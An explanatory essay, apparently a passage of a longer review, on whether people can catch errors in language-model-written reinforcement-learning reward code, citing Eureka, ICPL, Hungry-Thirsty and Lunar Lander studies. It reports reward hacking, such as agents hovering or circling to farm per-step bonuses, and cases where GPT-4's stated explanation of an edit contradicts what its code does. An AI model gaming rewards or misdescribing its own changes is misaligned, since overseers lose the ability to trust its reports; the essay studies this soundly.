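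Watching also helps people discover what they want. Hazra and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. Few people could write down what makes a jump look human, but 17 out of 20 agreed on which of two jumps looked better. Reading the code means comparing it with an intention the reader must already have, so watching is the better method for errors of style, where the specification is wrong because nobody had put the preference into words.

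### What watching misses

Some tasks depend on information that isn't visible on the screen. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robotic dog follows random commands, because viewers could not tell from the video whether it was obeying. Even visible qualities can be hard to judge. In one trial with the running humanoid, a volunteer picked a robot with a true score of 4.52 over one that scored 5.94, because the two were running in slightly different directions. The volunteer still rejected the robots that spun on the spot, and the scores improved in later rounds.

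Videos can also miss rare failures. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 100. REvolve's evaluators watch 400 clips per generation, or at most 25 for each of the 16 new programs. Even if every clip shows a different run, the chance that none of the 25 shows the failure is $0.99^{25}$, or about 78%. Evaluators would need to watch 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reading the code doesn't have this limit, because a term for a rare situation is as visible as any other.

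Videos also show evaluators how an agent behaves only in the surroundings where they were recorded. Hazra and colleagues took the reward program for driving that evaluators had shaped in one simulated neighbourhood and used it to train new agents elsewhere. In a setting with more moving cars, the agents lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while a human driver completed all of them. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the agent's vision system was at fault rather than the reward, and agents trained on Eureka's program and an expert's did worse. Still, the evaluators' approval in the first neighbourhood did little to predict how agents would perform in the second.

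The driving program itself contains what looks like an outright error. The task calls for a speed between 9 and 10.5 metres per second. The program calculates a speed score $s$, which is 1 in the middle of this range and −1 outside it, and then pays

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{s/0.5}}.$$

As printed, this formula has the wrong sign. It gives a reward of 0.24 in the middle of the range and 1.76 outside it. The program also caps the total reward at 1, so a car outside the range gets the maximum at every step, wherever it is on the road and however it steers, unless it crashes or drops below 4.5 metres per second. Inside the range, it can reach the maximum only with additional reward for lane position or smooth steering.

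If the agents trained on the program as printed, seven generations of human feedback did not remove this error. Evaluators were commenting on whether the car's speed was consistent, and a car holding a steady 7 metres per second could easily look well driven. The damage seems to have been limited, since the program had the best fitness score of any the researchers tested. When every safe step earns the maximum reward, an agent has little to learn except how to avoid crashing. But a designer who cared about the speed range would have wanted to know about the error, and could have found it by putting two numbers into the formula.

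REvolve's best program for opening a door has a similar flaw. Its distance penalty is 1 when the palm is at the handle and about 0.95 at a distance of 0.5, so it penalizes the agent slightly more for being close. A bonus of 100 for opening the door makes this almost irrelevant.

ICPL provides a third example. One volunteer's choices selected humanoid programs that contain penalties for force, extreme joint positions and large actions, each of the form $e^{-x/T}$, where $x$ is the quantity to discourage. As with Eureka's speed penalty for the hand, the program subtracts an expression that shrinks as $x$ grows, so the force penalty is largest when the robot uses no force. The weights are 0.01 to 0.02, while a forward speed of 4 earned about 54 in the first version, so no viewer could have noticed the effect. In the second version, the model lowered $T$ from 1 to 0.1 and wrote in a comment that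 this made the penalties more significant, when it actually made them smaller.

Yu and colleagues write that this program penalizes excessive force, extreme joint angles and large actions, as the variable names suggest. They evidently looked at the code, or at least its labels, but described the opposite of what it computes. So showing people the code would not guarantee that they notice its errors. Working through the formula can reveal this error, but watching more videos would not.

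Errors like these can be harmless at first, because the term's weight is small or the agent has not yet learned to exploit it. If a later round raises the weight, or the agent finds the exploit in a longer training run, its behaviour will change, and only then can a viewer see the effect. By that time, an agent has already trained on the error. Any correction that depends on video has this delay, and in ICPL each round kept participants waiting for several hours.

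### Why the designers leave the code out

Xie and colleagues chose their set-up so that people without expertise in programming or reinforcement learning could take part, and Ma and colleagues kept their comments colloquial with a similar aim. Including such people is a good reason not to require users to read code. The people who will live with a robot know best whether its behaviour suits them, and most do not write Python. Ma and colleagues also suggest that even expert designers tend to know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward function.

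Another argument for hiding the code is that seeing it could distort people's judgment of the behaviour. Someone who has just read a line labelled as a penalty for jerky movement may think the movement is smoother than it is. Yu and colleagues' description of their own program shows how persuasive such labels can be.

Neither argument is a reason for nobody else to read the code. A research group that recruits volunteers to watch videos has its own programmers, who could read it instead. In two of these studies, the programmers gave the feedback themselves.

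The workload doesn't rule out reading the code either. REvolve's 1,400 pairs of clips take 12 to 16 hours to watch if the two clips in each pair play side by side, and twice that if they play in turn. One search produces 112 programs, which a person could read in a little over nine hours at five minutes each. At the same pace, the 30 working programs from an ICPL experiment would take two and a half hours to read, and the experiment lasts two to three days because of the training. Someone could read each batch of six programs in half an hour before training begins.

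An easier compromise would be to show users the model's plain-English explanation of each edit, but such explanations can be wrong. Another variant of Eureka starts from a reward function that a person wrote, and Ma and colleagues give an example in which robotic hands throw and catch an object. The human-written reward was $e^{-10d - 0.2\theta}$, where $d$ is the object's distance from its goal and $\theta$ is the error in its rotation. GPT-4 wrote that it would try to make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance part unchanged. But its new program computed $e^{-12.5d - 0.1\theta}$, which halves the weight on rotation and raises the weight on distance by a quarter. The success rate rose from 33% to 64%, so neither the score nor a video would have given anyone a reason to check the explanation against the code.

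## Why can someone read every line and still miss what the optimizer will exploit?

A reader can catch a reversed penalty by putting two numbers into its formula. Many other specification errors are harder to find because a reward program contains only part of what determines an agent's behaviour. The rest comes from the environment (how the robot moves, when an episode ends), the discount factor and the learning algorithm, and most of it is in other files.

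### Same code, different best behaviour

Suppose a robot's reward code has two terms. It pays 0.8 for every step the robot hovers near a goal, and 50 once for finishing the task, which ends the episode. The robot is already near the goal and has 140 steps left. Finishing at once earns 50. Hovering until time runs out earns

$$0.8\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{139}) = 0.8\,\frac{1-\gamma^{140}}{1-\gamma},$$

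or simply $0.8 \times 140$ if there is no discounting.

| Discount factor | Hovering for 140 steps | Finishing at once | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 112 | 50 | Hovering |
| 0.99 | 60 | 50 | Hovering |
| 0.98 | 38 | 50 | Finishing |

The code is the same in every row, so a reader who doesn't know the discount factor can't tell whether the program contains a specification error.

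The robot could also hover for a while and then finish. Delaying the finish by one step adds 0.8 and shrinks the bonus from 50 to $50\gamma$, so delaying increases the return whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.984. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the best plan is to hover for 139 steps and finish on the last step of the episode, for a return of about 73. A fitness function that checks only whether the robot finished would count this as a complete success.

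The environment matters as much as the discount factor. With 60 steps left instead of 140, hovering to the end is worth at most 48, less than the 50 for finishing at once. If the simulator let the robot carry on after finishing, it could collect the 50 first and hover afterwards, so it wouldn't have to choose between them. Neither the time limit nor the rule that ends the episode has to appear in the reward code.

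This example is constructed, but the pattern is known. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that per-step bonuses can favour longer runs and delayed endings. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), each added shaping term gives the policy something else to exploit.

There is an exception. Let $\Phi(s)$ be a number that measures how promising a state is, such as closeness to the goal, and let the shaping term for a move from $s$ to $s'$ be

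$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole run, nearly everything in the discounted sum of these terms cancels. If $\Phi$ is 0 wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This is the same for every behaviour, so an agent gains nothing by circling or waiting. Wang and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that such terms never change which behaviour is best. But neither their system nor Eureka requires the language model to write terms of this form, and a reader still needs to know $\gamma$ to verify one.

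The language model often has no more information than the reader. To save money, Ma and colleagues left most of the simulator's code out of Eureka's prompts, so GPT-4 writes its first reward programs without the rule that ends an episode. Later prompts include the average episode lengths, but only in the training summary.

### Four numbers on a grid

Even simple reward code can be hard to judge. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) experimented with a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty. Food is in one corner, water is in another, and walls block some of the paths. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's task is to spend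 as many of them as possible not hungry.

A reward function for this world is just four numbers, $[a, b, c, d]$, which is about as short as reward code can get. The agent receives $a$ when it is hungry and thirsty, $b$ when it is only hungry, $c$ when it is only thirsty and $d$ when it is neither. The task itself corresponds to $[0, 0, 1, 1]$.

Booth and colleagues filled the four places with values between −1 and 1. They discarded combinations that plainly reward staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each one with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, then changed one setting and trained again. The score was the total number of steps the agent spent fed during training.

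They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.12 means that the two rankings order 56% of pairs of reward functions the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a tau of 0.11.

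The choice of algorithm mattered too. Booth and colleagues used four algorithms to test 107 reward functions written by people, and tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The reward function $[-0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]$ had an average score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Training lasted a million steps, so the DDQN agents were fed 23% of the time, while the A2C agents were fed for about one step in every 47 episodes.

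That pair was among the most extreme in a large set of comparisons, so chance probably exaggerated the gap. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test 30 times, the intervals they report centre on about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank from a factor of about 2,000 to nine, which is still large.

These experiments mostly show failure to learn, which is different from specification error. When an agent fails to learn, the reward function may be fine, but the agent never finds the behaviour that scores best. Booth and colleagues read the score of 107 as a sign that the agents never learned the best policy. Because the scores add up over the whole of training, a reward function that teaches the right behaviour slowly also ranks low. The A2C result therefore doesn't show that someone who read $[-0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]$ and found it reasonable was wrong.

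The boundary is less clear at low discount factors. On the larger grid, food and water can be 16 steps apart. A reward 16 steps away keeps 85% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, but about 0.0015% at 0.5. At the lower discount factor, an agent that hardly moves may be maximizing its return correctly.

Two other reward functions, from Booth and colleagues' study of how experts design them, do contain specification errors. Under $[-1, 0.3, -0.35, 1]$, the best behaviour is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. The other, $[-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]$, is correct on some maps and wrong on others. When food and water are in adjacent corners of the small grid, three moves apart, an agent that leaves the water has a 73% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again. In opposite corners, they are nine moves apart and the chance drops to 39%. Since the agent already earns 0.5 per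 step for being hungry but not thirsty, the trip is no longer worth making. The four numbers are the same on both maps, so reading them more carefully would not reveal the problem.

How much the reward program matters relative to other factors varies between tasks. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five model-written reward functions per task, using the same five random seeds for each function, for 25 runs per task. In a grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, it accounted for an estimated 7%. Both estimates are imprecise, especially the second, which has an interval from 0% to 63%. All the runs used one algorithm, PPO, so the comparison leaves out the differences that Booth and colleagues studied.

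The length of training can matter more than the reward. With its standard reward, the hopping robot scored 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. The 882 score was higher than any it achieved with the model-written rewards. On their two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues found that agents learned less smoothly from Eureka's rewards than from human-written ones, and suspected this was because the algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human versions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report that the share of episodes with reward hacking ranged from 17.8% to 26.4% depending on the algorithm, but they give too little detail about their experiments for these figures to be strong evidence.

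### What a reader needs to find an error

Errors in reward code differ in how much a reader has to know to find them.

| What the reader needs | Typical error | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| The code alone | A wrong sign or a missing term | Eureka's reversed distance term for the robotic hand |
| The code and some arithmetic | A repeated reward that outweighs finishing the task | A bonus for every forward step in the key-and-door task of Wang and colleagues |
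| The code and the environment | A misunderstanding of how the simulator works | Action numbers that the model matched to the wrong actions, also from Wang and colleagues |
| A training run | A reward function that permits several behaviours, or one that is hard to learn from | Eureka's squat-jumping humanoid |

A reader can see from the code that a term is missing, but only if they think to look for it. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an automated search for rewards that train a language model to reason. Three of the 50 rewards it found led to very poor results. One of them adds 3 when the model's reasoning is between 100 and 400 characters long and subtracts 1 otherwise. It doesn't check the answer, and the model trained with it got 9.4% of answers right.

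Another of the three subtracts 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the reasoning and otherwise adds 1. A model that works a problem out will usually write the answer down on the way, so the rule punishes successful reasoning, even though it looks like a sensible guard against leaking the answer. Accuracy was 5.5%. A reader can spot the flaw without any calculation by briefly considering what a good solution looks like.

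A reader has to do some arithmetic to see the problem with the forward-step bonus. One program that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for the key-and-door task gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for each forward step. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, then with the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, 69 forward steps are worth more than finishing immediately. The agent walked in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. Agents with no shaping completed it only 2.3% of the time, so the task was hard to learn anyway, but agents trained with a hand-written reward completed it 100% of the time.

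Arithmetic also shows which terms have any influence. In one of Eureka's programs for the running humanoid, the reward was $e^{v} + e^{h}$, where $v$ is forward speed and $h$ is the height of the torso. Although the two terms look evenly matched, at a speed of 5, going 0.1 faster adds about 15.6 to the reward, while raising the torso from 1.1 to 1.2 adds about 0.3. GPT-4 concluded that the posture term had little effect only after training, when the summary showed that it had stayed around 3.3 while the speed term had passed 200. A reader who knew roughly how fast the robot runs could have calculated this beforehand.

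Other errors are invisible to a reader who doesn't know the environment. In Wang and colleagues' grid world, the code refers to actions by number. Counting from 0, action 4 drops an object and action 5 opens a door. If a program gives a bonus for action 4 and a comment next to it mentions opening the door, the reader can't see the mismatch from the code alone. Wang and colleagues found that models repeatedly made this kind of mistake when the prompt described the interface only briefly.

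When the prompt listed every action and variable, all the evaluated programs passed an automatic check for undocumented variables and invalid action numbers. This is an improvement, but the check can't detect when the model has matched a valid number to the wrong action.

Bugs in a simulator's physics are even harder to catch by reading the reward code, because they aren't in it. Shihab and colleagues list these bugs among the known targets of reward hacking. For example, if a robot can gain speed by pushing its foot through the floor, a reward for speed will reinforce that behavior.

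### Moving help from one group to another

In one public health example, the missing information is about people. For *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers phone some of the women to keep them listening, but there are too few workers to phone everyone. A restless bandit is a mathematical model of this kind of problem, in which a planner divides a limited resource among many people whose situations change whether or not they receive any of it.

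In the DLM system, someone states a priority in ordinary language, such as favouring a particular group. Gemini Pro then writes reward code that uses a woman's age, education, income and other features, and whether she is currently listening. Behari and colleagues list interpretability as a benefit of using code. But the code does not contain the probability that a call will get a given woman to listen, so a reader cannot tell from the code who will be called.

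Suppose a planner has ten calls to assign. On average, a call gains 0.4 listeners among older mothers and 0.3 among younger ones. If the reward is 1 per listener, the planner gives all ten calls to the older group and gains four listeners. An official who wants to help younger mothers raises their reward to 1.2, but the allocation stays the same because $0.3 \times 1.2 = 0.36$ is still less than 0.4. The official then raises it to 1.5. Someone reading the code sees only that 1.2 became 1.5, but the product is now 0.45, so all ten calls move to the younger group and the total gain falls to three listeners.

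Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Balancing Act* that changing a model-written reward to suit one preference can affect other groups very differently. Their system therefore uses a separate adjudicator, not the language model, to select the reward function according to a rule the user has chosen for weighing the groups' interests. In their experiments, this produced more effective and more balanced choices than letting a language model select.

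DLM also selects by outcomes. It trains a planner on each candidate, simulates the results and reports what percentage of all good outcomes goes to each age, education and income group. A language model then picks the candidate that best fits the original request. This is sensible because a simulation includes the probabilities that the code leaves out. However, in the example above, the reported percentages would show the younger mothers' share rising but not the total gain falling from four to three. Behari and colleagues tested DLM only in simulation, without using it to allocate real calls.

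### What only training reveals

A reader who knew the code, the arithmetic and the environment would still miss some failures. The last of the three poor rewards from the automated search gives 5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning and smaller amounts for correct answers with longer reasoning. The study reports that all three lacked a condition for correctness, but this one, as described, rewards only correct answers. Its highest-scoring behaviour is to answer correctly and briefly, which is presumably what anyone would want, yet the trained model got only 3% of answers right.

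According to the study, the large bonus for short reasoning dominated training before the model had learned to solve any problems. An experienced reader might have suspected this but could not have derived it from the reward function, because it depends on what the model could already do when training began. The outcome for Eureka's squat-jumping humanoid similarly depended on whether the agent found running or jumping first.

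This category limits what any audit of reward code can achieve, but it may be the least worrying for safety. An agent that fails to learn usually gets a low score, so the failure is visible. The hovering robot is more troubling because it learns exactly what the code rewards and can still pass a success test.

### Good code that looks wrong

A reader can also make the opposite mistake and reject a reward function that works. Ma and colleagues calculated the rewards that Eureka's programs and human-written ones for the same tasks would give at every step of a training run, then measured the correlation between them. Most of Eureka's programs correlated only weakly with the human versions and still trained better agents. The correlation was lower on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that Eureka can discover principles that "run counter to human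 intuition".

The paper prints two of these programs. One is the drawer-opening program from the first section, whose exponential term gives hundreds of times more reward for an open drawer than for staying at the handle. Its correlation with the human-written reward was −0.30, but it improved on training with the fitness function directly by about 12 times as much as the human-written reward did. A reader who did the arithmetic would have had no reason to reject it.

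A negative correlation between two reward functions is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because it compares rewards step by step, while an agent maximizes their sum. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward function can change the reward at every step, enough to make the correlation negative, without changing which behaviour is best.

The other program, for a robotic hand that turns an object, had a correlation of −0.26 and an improvement 1.45 times as large as the human version's. This one does look wrong. It describes orientations with quaternions, sets of four numbers in which $q$ and $-q$ stand for the same orientation. If $p$ is the product of the object's quaternion and the target's, then $p$ is 1 or −1 when the object is correctly turned and 0 when it is half a turn away. The program calculates

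$$e^{-0.5\,\min(p,\;1-p)}.$$

The orientation is correct at both $p = 1$ and $p = -1$, and worst at $p = 0$. The result is about 1.65 at $p = -1$, the highest value possible, but only 1 at $p = 1$, the same as at $p = 0$. A careful reader who checked only $p = 1$ and $p = 0$ could reasonably reject the program. According to a comment in the code, taking the minimum keeps the value between 0 and 1, but it doesn't, which is probably why the program works.

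The distance term is also odd. A fingertip 0.05 from the object contributes 0.61, while one more than 0.1 away contributes the maximum of 1, although a separate penalty of 0.5 applies if any fingertip is that far away. Ma and colleagues don't comment on either oddity. A lucky accident of notation seems to explain the orientation term, at least, better than a new design principle does. Rejecting the program might even have been wise, because if another simulator always used the sign that makes $p$ positive, the peak at −1 would vanish and the term would no longer favour the correct orientation over the worst.

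Automatic alarms can err in the same direction. Wang and colleagues' system warns the language model of possible reward hacking when an agent's average reward is above 0.5 but its success rate is below 20%. The walking robots had no success test, so the system always recorded their success rate as zero and issued the warning in every round. In response, the model kept removing useful terms from the reward. How much harm this did is less clear, because the average score was slightly lower than without any revision on one robot and slightly higher on the other.

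On a harder grid task, success rose from 71% to 100% when Wang and colleagues switched the alarm off, and they suspect that false alarms had been making good programs worse. But the improvement could easily be chance, because each figure comes from only three runs and the random variation is large. Switching off a different alarm lowered success from 71% to 18%, even though that alarm could never have gone off in runs of that length.

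*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some inaccuracies in a reward can help when training language models. If so, a reader who finds an error in reward code still has to judge its effect on training, which the code doesn't show, before deciding whether to remove it.

Rejecting a good program does little harm when a system writes 16 candidates per round, since another is probably nearly as good. It could do more harm on difficult tasks, where Eureka's programs differed most from the human-written ones and a reader who judges by familiarity would be most likely to reject them. Ma and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the programs before training, so it is unknown how often readers would make this mistake.

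## How well do practitioners predict behaviour from a reward function alone?

Researchers have twice used Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world in which an agent cannot eat while it is thirsty, to test how well people trained in reinforcement learning handle reward functions. It avoids most of the obstacles to understanding reward code. Its rules fit in a paragraph and its reward function is four numbers, so a careful reader has everything needed to work out which behaviour scores highest.

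### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 practitioners who had done research in reinforcement learning to choose the better of two reward functions. Before they started, the practitioners took a short quiz on the game's rules and played it themselves.

Participants also saw clips of 12 runs, which a domain expert had supposedly ranked from best to worst. They had to pick the reward function that better matched the expert's preferences. The ranking actually came from the task's own measure, the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. The researchers trained agents on every reward function with three algorithms and many settings, and counted a choice as correct if agents trained on the chosen function did better.

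Each person made four choices under each of three conditions. When they had only the reward functions and the ranked clips, they chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Six of the 11 people did no better than chance.

Three people got every unaided choice right. The published averages fit 29 correct choices out of 44, so the other eight people would have got 17 out of 32 right, or 53%. If all 11 had been guessing, the chance of three or more perfect scores would be about 3%, so at least some of the three could probably do the task. But one of these three wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess".

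Six people spent longer choosing without help than with it, and still chose worse without it. Another comment was that the clips contained all the necessary information but working through them on paper would be slow. Participants could therefore have done an audit by calculation, but most either didn't try or got it wrong.

The published list of pairs suggests that a much quicker check would have worked. The four numbers are the rewards for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Here are three of the 12 pairs, with the average number of steps that trained agents spent fed in a 200-step episode. The best possible average is about 96.

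| Better function | Steps fed | Worse function | Steps fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 10, 10] | 49.7 | [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] | 1.6 |
| [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] | 31.6 | [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5] | 1.2 |
| [−0.9, −0.7, −0.4, 1.1] | 39.1 | [−1, 0, 0.5, 1] | 30.8 |

The functions in the middle row differ only in the second number, the agent's reward for waiting at the water without eating. In 11 of the 12 pairs, this number is positive in the worse function and zero or negative in the better one. Someone who rejected every function that rewards waiting, and guessed on the remaining pair, would get 96% right on average. This rule is easier to spot once the results are known, but a participant in an earlier experiment stated it aloud, as described below.

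The test also counted some choices as wrong that may not have been misreadings. Four of the pairs include [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1]. By a rough calculation, going for food under this function earns about 0.27 per step even when food and water are as far apart as possible, while waiting at the water earns at most 0.2. The function therefore rewards the right behaviour, but the agents failed to learn that behaviour. A participant who chose this function may have understood what it rewards but misjudged how easily agents could learn from it.

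### How the alignment score works

In the other two conditions, participants also saw a score for each reward function, which Muslimani and colleagues call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (a trajectory is a recorded run). A person ranks a set of runs. The return of each run under the reward function, at a given discount factor, produces a second ranking. The coefficient is the agreement between the two, measured by a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties, known as tau-b:

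$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs of runs that are in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only in the ranking by return, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Their example is a car with four possible outcomes. One is a gamble in which the car drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, for an average return of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$.

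| Outcome | Return | Rank by return | A person's likely rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% safe drive, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on whether gambling is better than staying parked. There are no ties, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. A larger penalty for crashing would fix the disagreement. At −90, gambling and staying parked would be worth the same, and any harsher penalty would put them in the right order.

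If the gamble were missing from the list, the two rankings would match and the coefficient would be 1. The coefficient can reveal an error only if the ranked runs include behaviour that exposes it. PROF's comparison with recorded runs has the same weakness. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend choosing different kinds of runs. In the grid world, scores based on 12 runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200 runs. With 25 runs, the average correlation was 0.93.

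The coefficient does have an advantage over reading. It stays the same when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, which makes a function look different without changing which runs it favours. The researchers prove that this also holds for shaping terms of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ when tasks continue indefinitely and the runs being compared start in the same way.

In the third condition, participants also saw a plot that linked the rank the expert gave each run to its rank by return.

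| What participants had | Correct choices | Average time | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 661 seconds | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 334 seconds | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and plot | 95% | 393 seconds | 1.83 |

The improvements in accuracy and workload are statistically significant, but the differences in time are not. The "41%" increase in success rate that the paper's abstract attributes to the coefficient is relative. The gain was 28 percentage points with the coefficient alone and 30 with the plot as well. The averages are consistent with 29 correct choices out of 44 with neither aid, 41 with the coefficient (41% more than 29) and 42 with both.

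These gains don't show that people understood the reward functions better. A participant could pick the function with the higher score, and the score was based on a ranking from the same measure that decided the right answers. Most participants felt they understood more, and one said the plot showed which behaviour a function favoured. Removing the score again and checking whether participants still chose well would have tested understanding better.

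The times in the table don't include the time people spend watching and ranking the runs. Ranking can be automatic for a task like Hungry-Thirsty, which already has a simple measure of success, but people would have to rank the runs for driving or humanlike jumping.

### Writing the four numbers

Booth and colleagues had earlier asked 30 people to write reward functions for the same world. They called participants experts if they had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a class that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose the four rewards, a learning algorithm and its settings. Unlike the practitioners who chose between pairs, they could train agents and see the results, and had to train at least three. The ten best entries earned a $10 bonus.

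The researchers calculated the best behaviour under each final reward function directly, so that an agent's failure to learn would not count against the function. A function passed if, in all 12 placements of food and water, this behaviour kept the agent fed for as long as the best behaviour for the task itself. Sixteen of the 30 functions (53%) failed.

Five of these were wrong even with food and water in adjacent corners. The other 11 worked there but failed when food and water were in opposite corners. Someone watching the agent could easily miss the second kind of error, because the agent behaves perfectly in an easy layout. The software picked a random layout each time a participant trained an agent, and participants tried only about four reward functions on average, so some may never have tested theirs on the hardest layout.

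Booth and colleagues analyzed what participants said while they worked. Most participants (83%) judged how good each situation was in itself and gave better situations higher rewards. Only 30% mentioned rewards adding up over time or how often the agent would be in each situation. Booth and colleagues identify this habit of judging situations in isolation as the main cause of the errors.

Participant P25 shows how the mistake happens. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best (1), that being both is worst (−1), and that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger, and so chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. These values are sensible as a ranking of situations, since an agent that isn't thirsty is at least ready to eat.

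Now suppose food and water are nine moves apart and a trip to the food goes well. The agent earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, for a total of 2.7. It then eats for ten steps on average before it gets thirsty, earning 1 on each of the first nine and −0.35 on the last, for a total of 8.65. Finally, it walks back hungry and thirsty for nine steps at −1 each. The whole trip earns 2.35 over 28 steps.

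If the agent had stayed at the water for those 28 steps, it would have earned 8.4, or about 5 if it still got thirsty one step in ten. Most trips would earn less than this one, because the agent usually gets thirsty before it reaches the food. The agent therefore earns the most by staying and drinking indefinitely. No single number in P25's function looks wrong, so a reader sees the error only by adding up the rewards for a whole trip.

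Thinking about sums did not guarantee success either. P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. That rule would have settled 11 of the 12 pairs in the later study. Yet P23's final function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], gives 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and it works only on some maps. Unless the remark was hindsight, P23 knew the principle and didn't apply it.

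Many participants also replaced a good draft with a worse one. Twenty-two people tried several functions and ended with one that was correct in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a draft that performed much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. P20, for example, replaced [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] with [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With the DDQN algorithm, agents using the draft spent about 138,000 training steps fed, compared with about 1,000 for the final version. These tests used standard settings, so some final versions may have suited the participants' own settings.

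Practitioners seldom rely on prediction alone in their own work. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, also by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

### Eight weights for a lunar lander

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, ran an experiment closer to reward code. They asked 11 practitioners to set the weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated craft that has to land between two flags. The function adds up eight terms. Four measure changes in the craft's distance from the landing pad, its speed, its tilt and the number of legs touching the ground. The other four record whether the craft is firing its side engine, firing its main engine, crashing or landing safely. Participants had a description and pseudocode for every term.

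One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared 148 pairs of clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. Each time they changed a weight, the software recalculated the return of every run they had seen, so they could check whether the expert's choice now scored higher. Six participants also saw the coefficient, but even the five who did not had far more help than someone who only reads a reward function.

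The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights and tested them in 125 landings. On average, agents reached the pad in 63% of landings in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it. The reported p-value is 0.042 on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The study had 11 people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

The individual results are more informative than the averages. In this table, a reversed or risky incentive is one that rewards the craft for crashing, firing its engines or moving away from the pad.

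| Saw the coefficient? | Final coefficient | Landings on the pad | Adjustments | Reversed or risky incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.68 | 0% | 8 | |
| No | 0.61 | 0% | 21 | |
| No | 0.24 | 0% | 79 | Crashing, firing both engines |
| No | 0.41 | 0% | 54 | Moving away, firing both engines |
| No | 0.64 | 99% | 86 | |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% | 19 | |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% | 5 | |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% | 16 | Moving away |
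| Yes | 0.73 | 17% | 55 | |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% | 80 | |
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% | 89 | |

Two participants gave a positive weight to the change in distance, which rewards the craft for moving away from the pad. This resembles the reversed distance term that GPT-4 wrote for Eureka's robotic hand. The error remained through 16 adjustments in one case and 54 in the other, even though the participants could see a description of the term.

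The function with a coefficient of 0.24 gives 100 for landing safely, but also 5 for each step the side engine fires and 1 for each step the main engine fires. Firing both engines for 17 steps earns 102, more than the landing bonus, and hovering doesn't end the episode. As with P25's function, a small repeated reward outweighs the goal. The same participant also gave 20 for crashing, perhaps to match the expert, who preferred a quick crash to a long hover that was bound to end in one.

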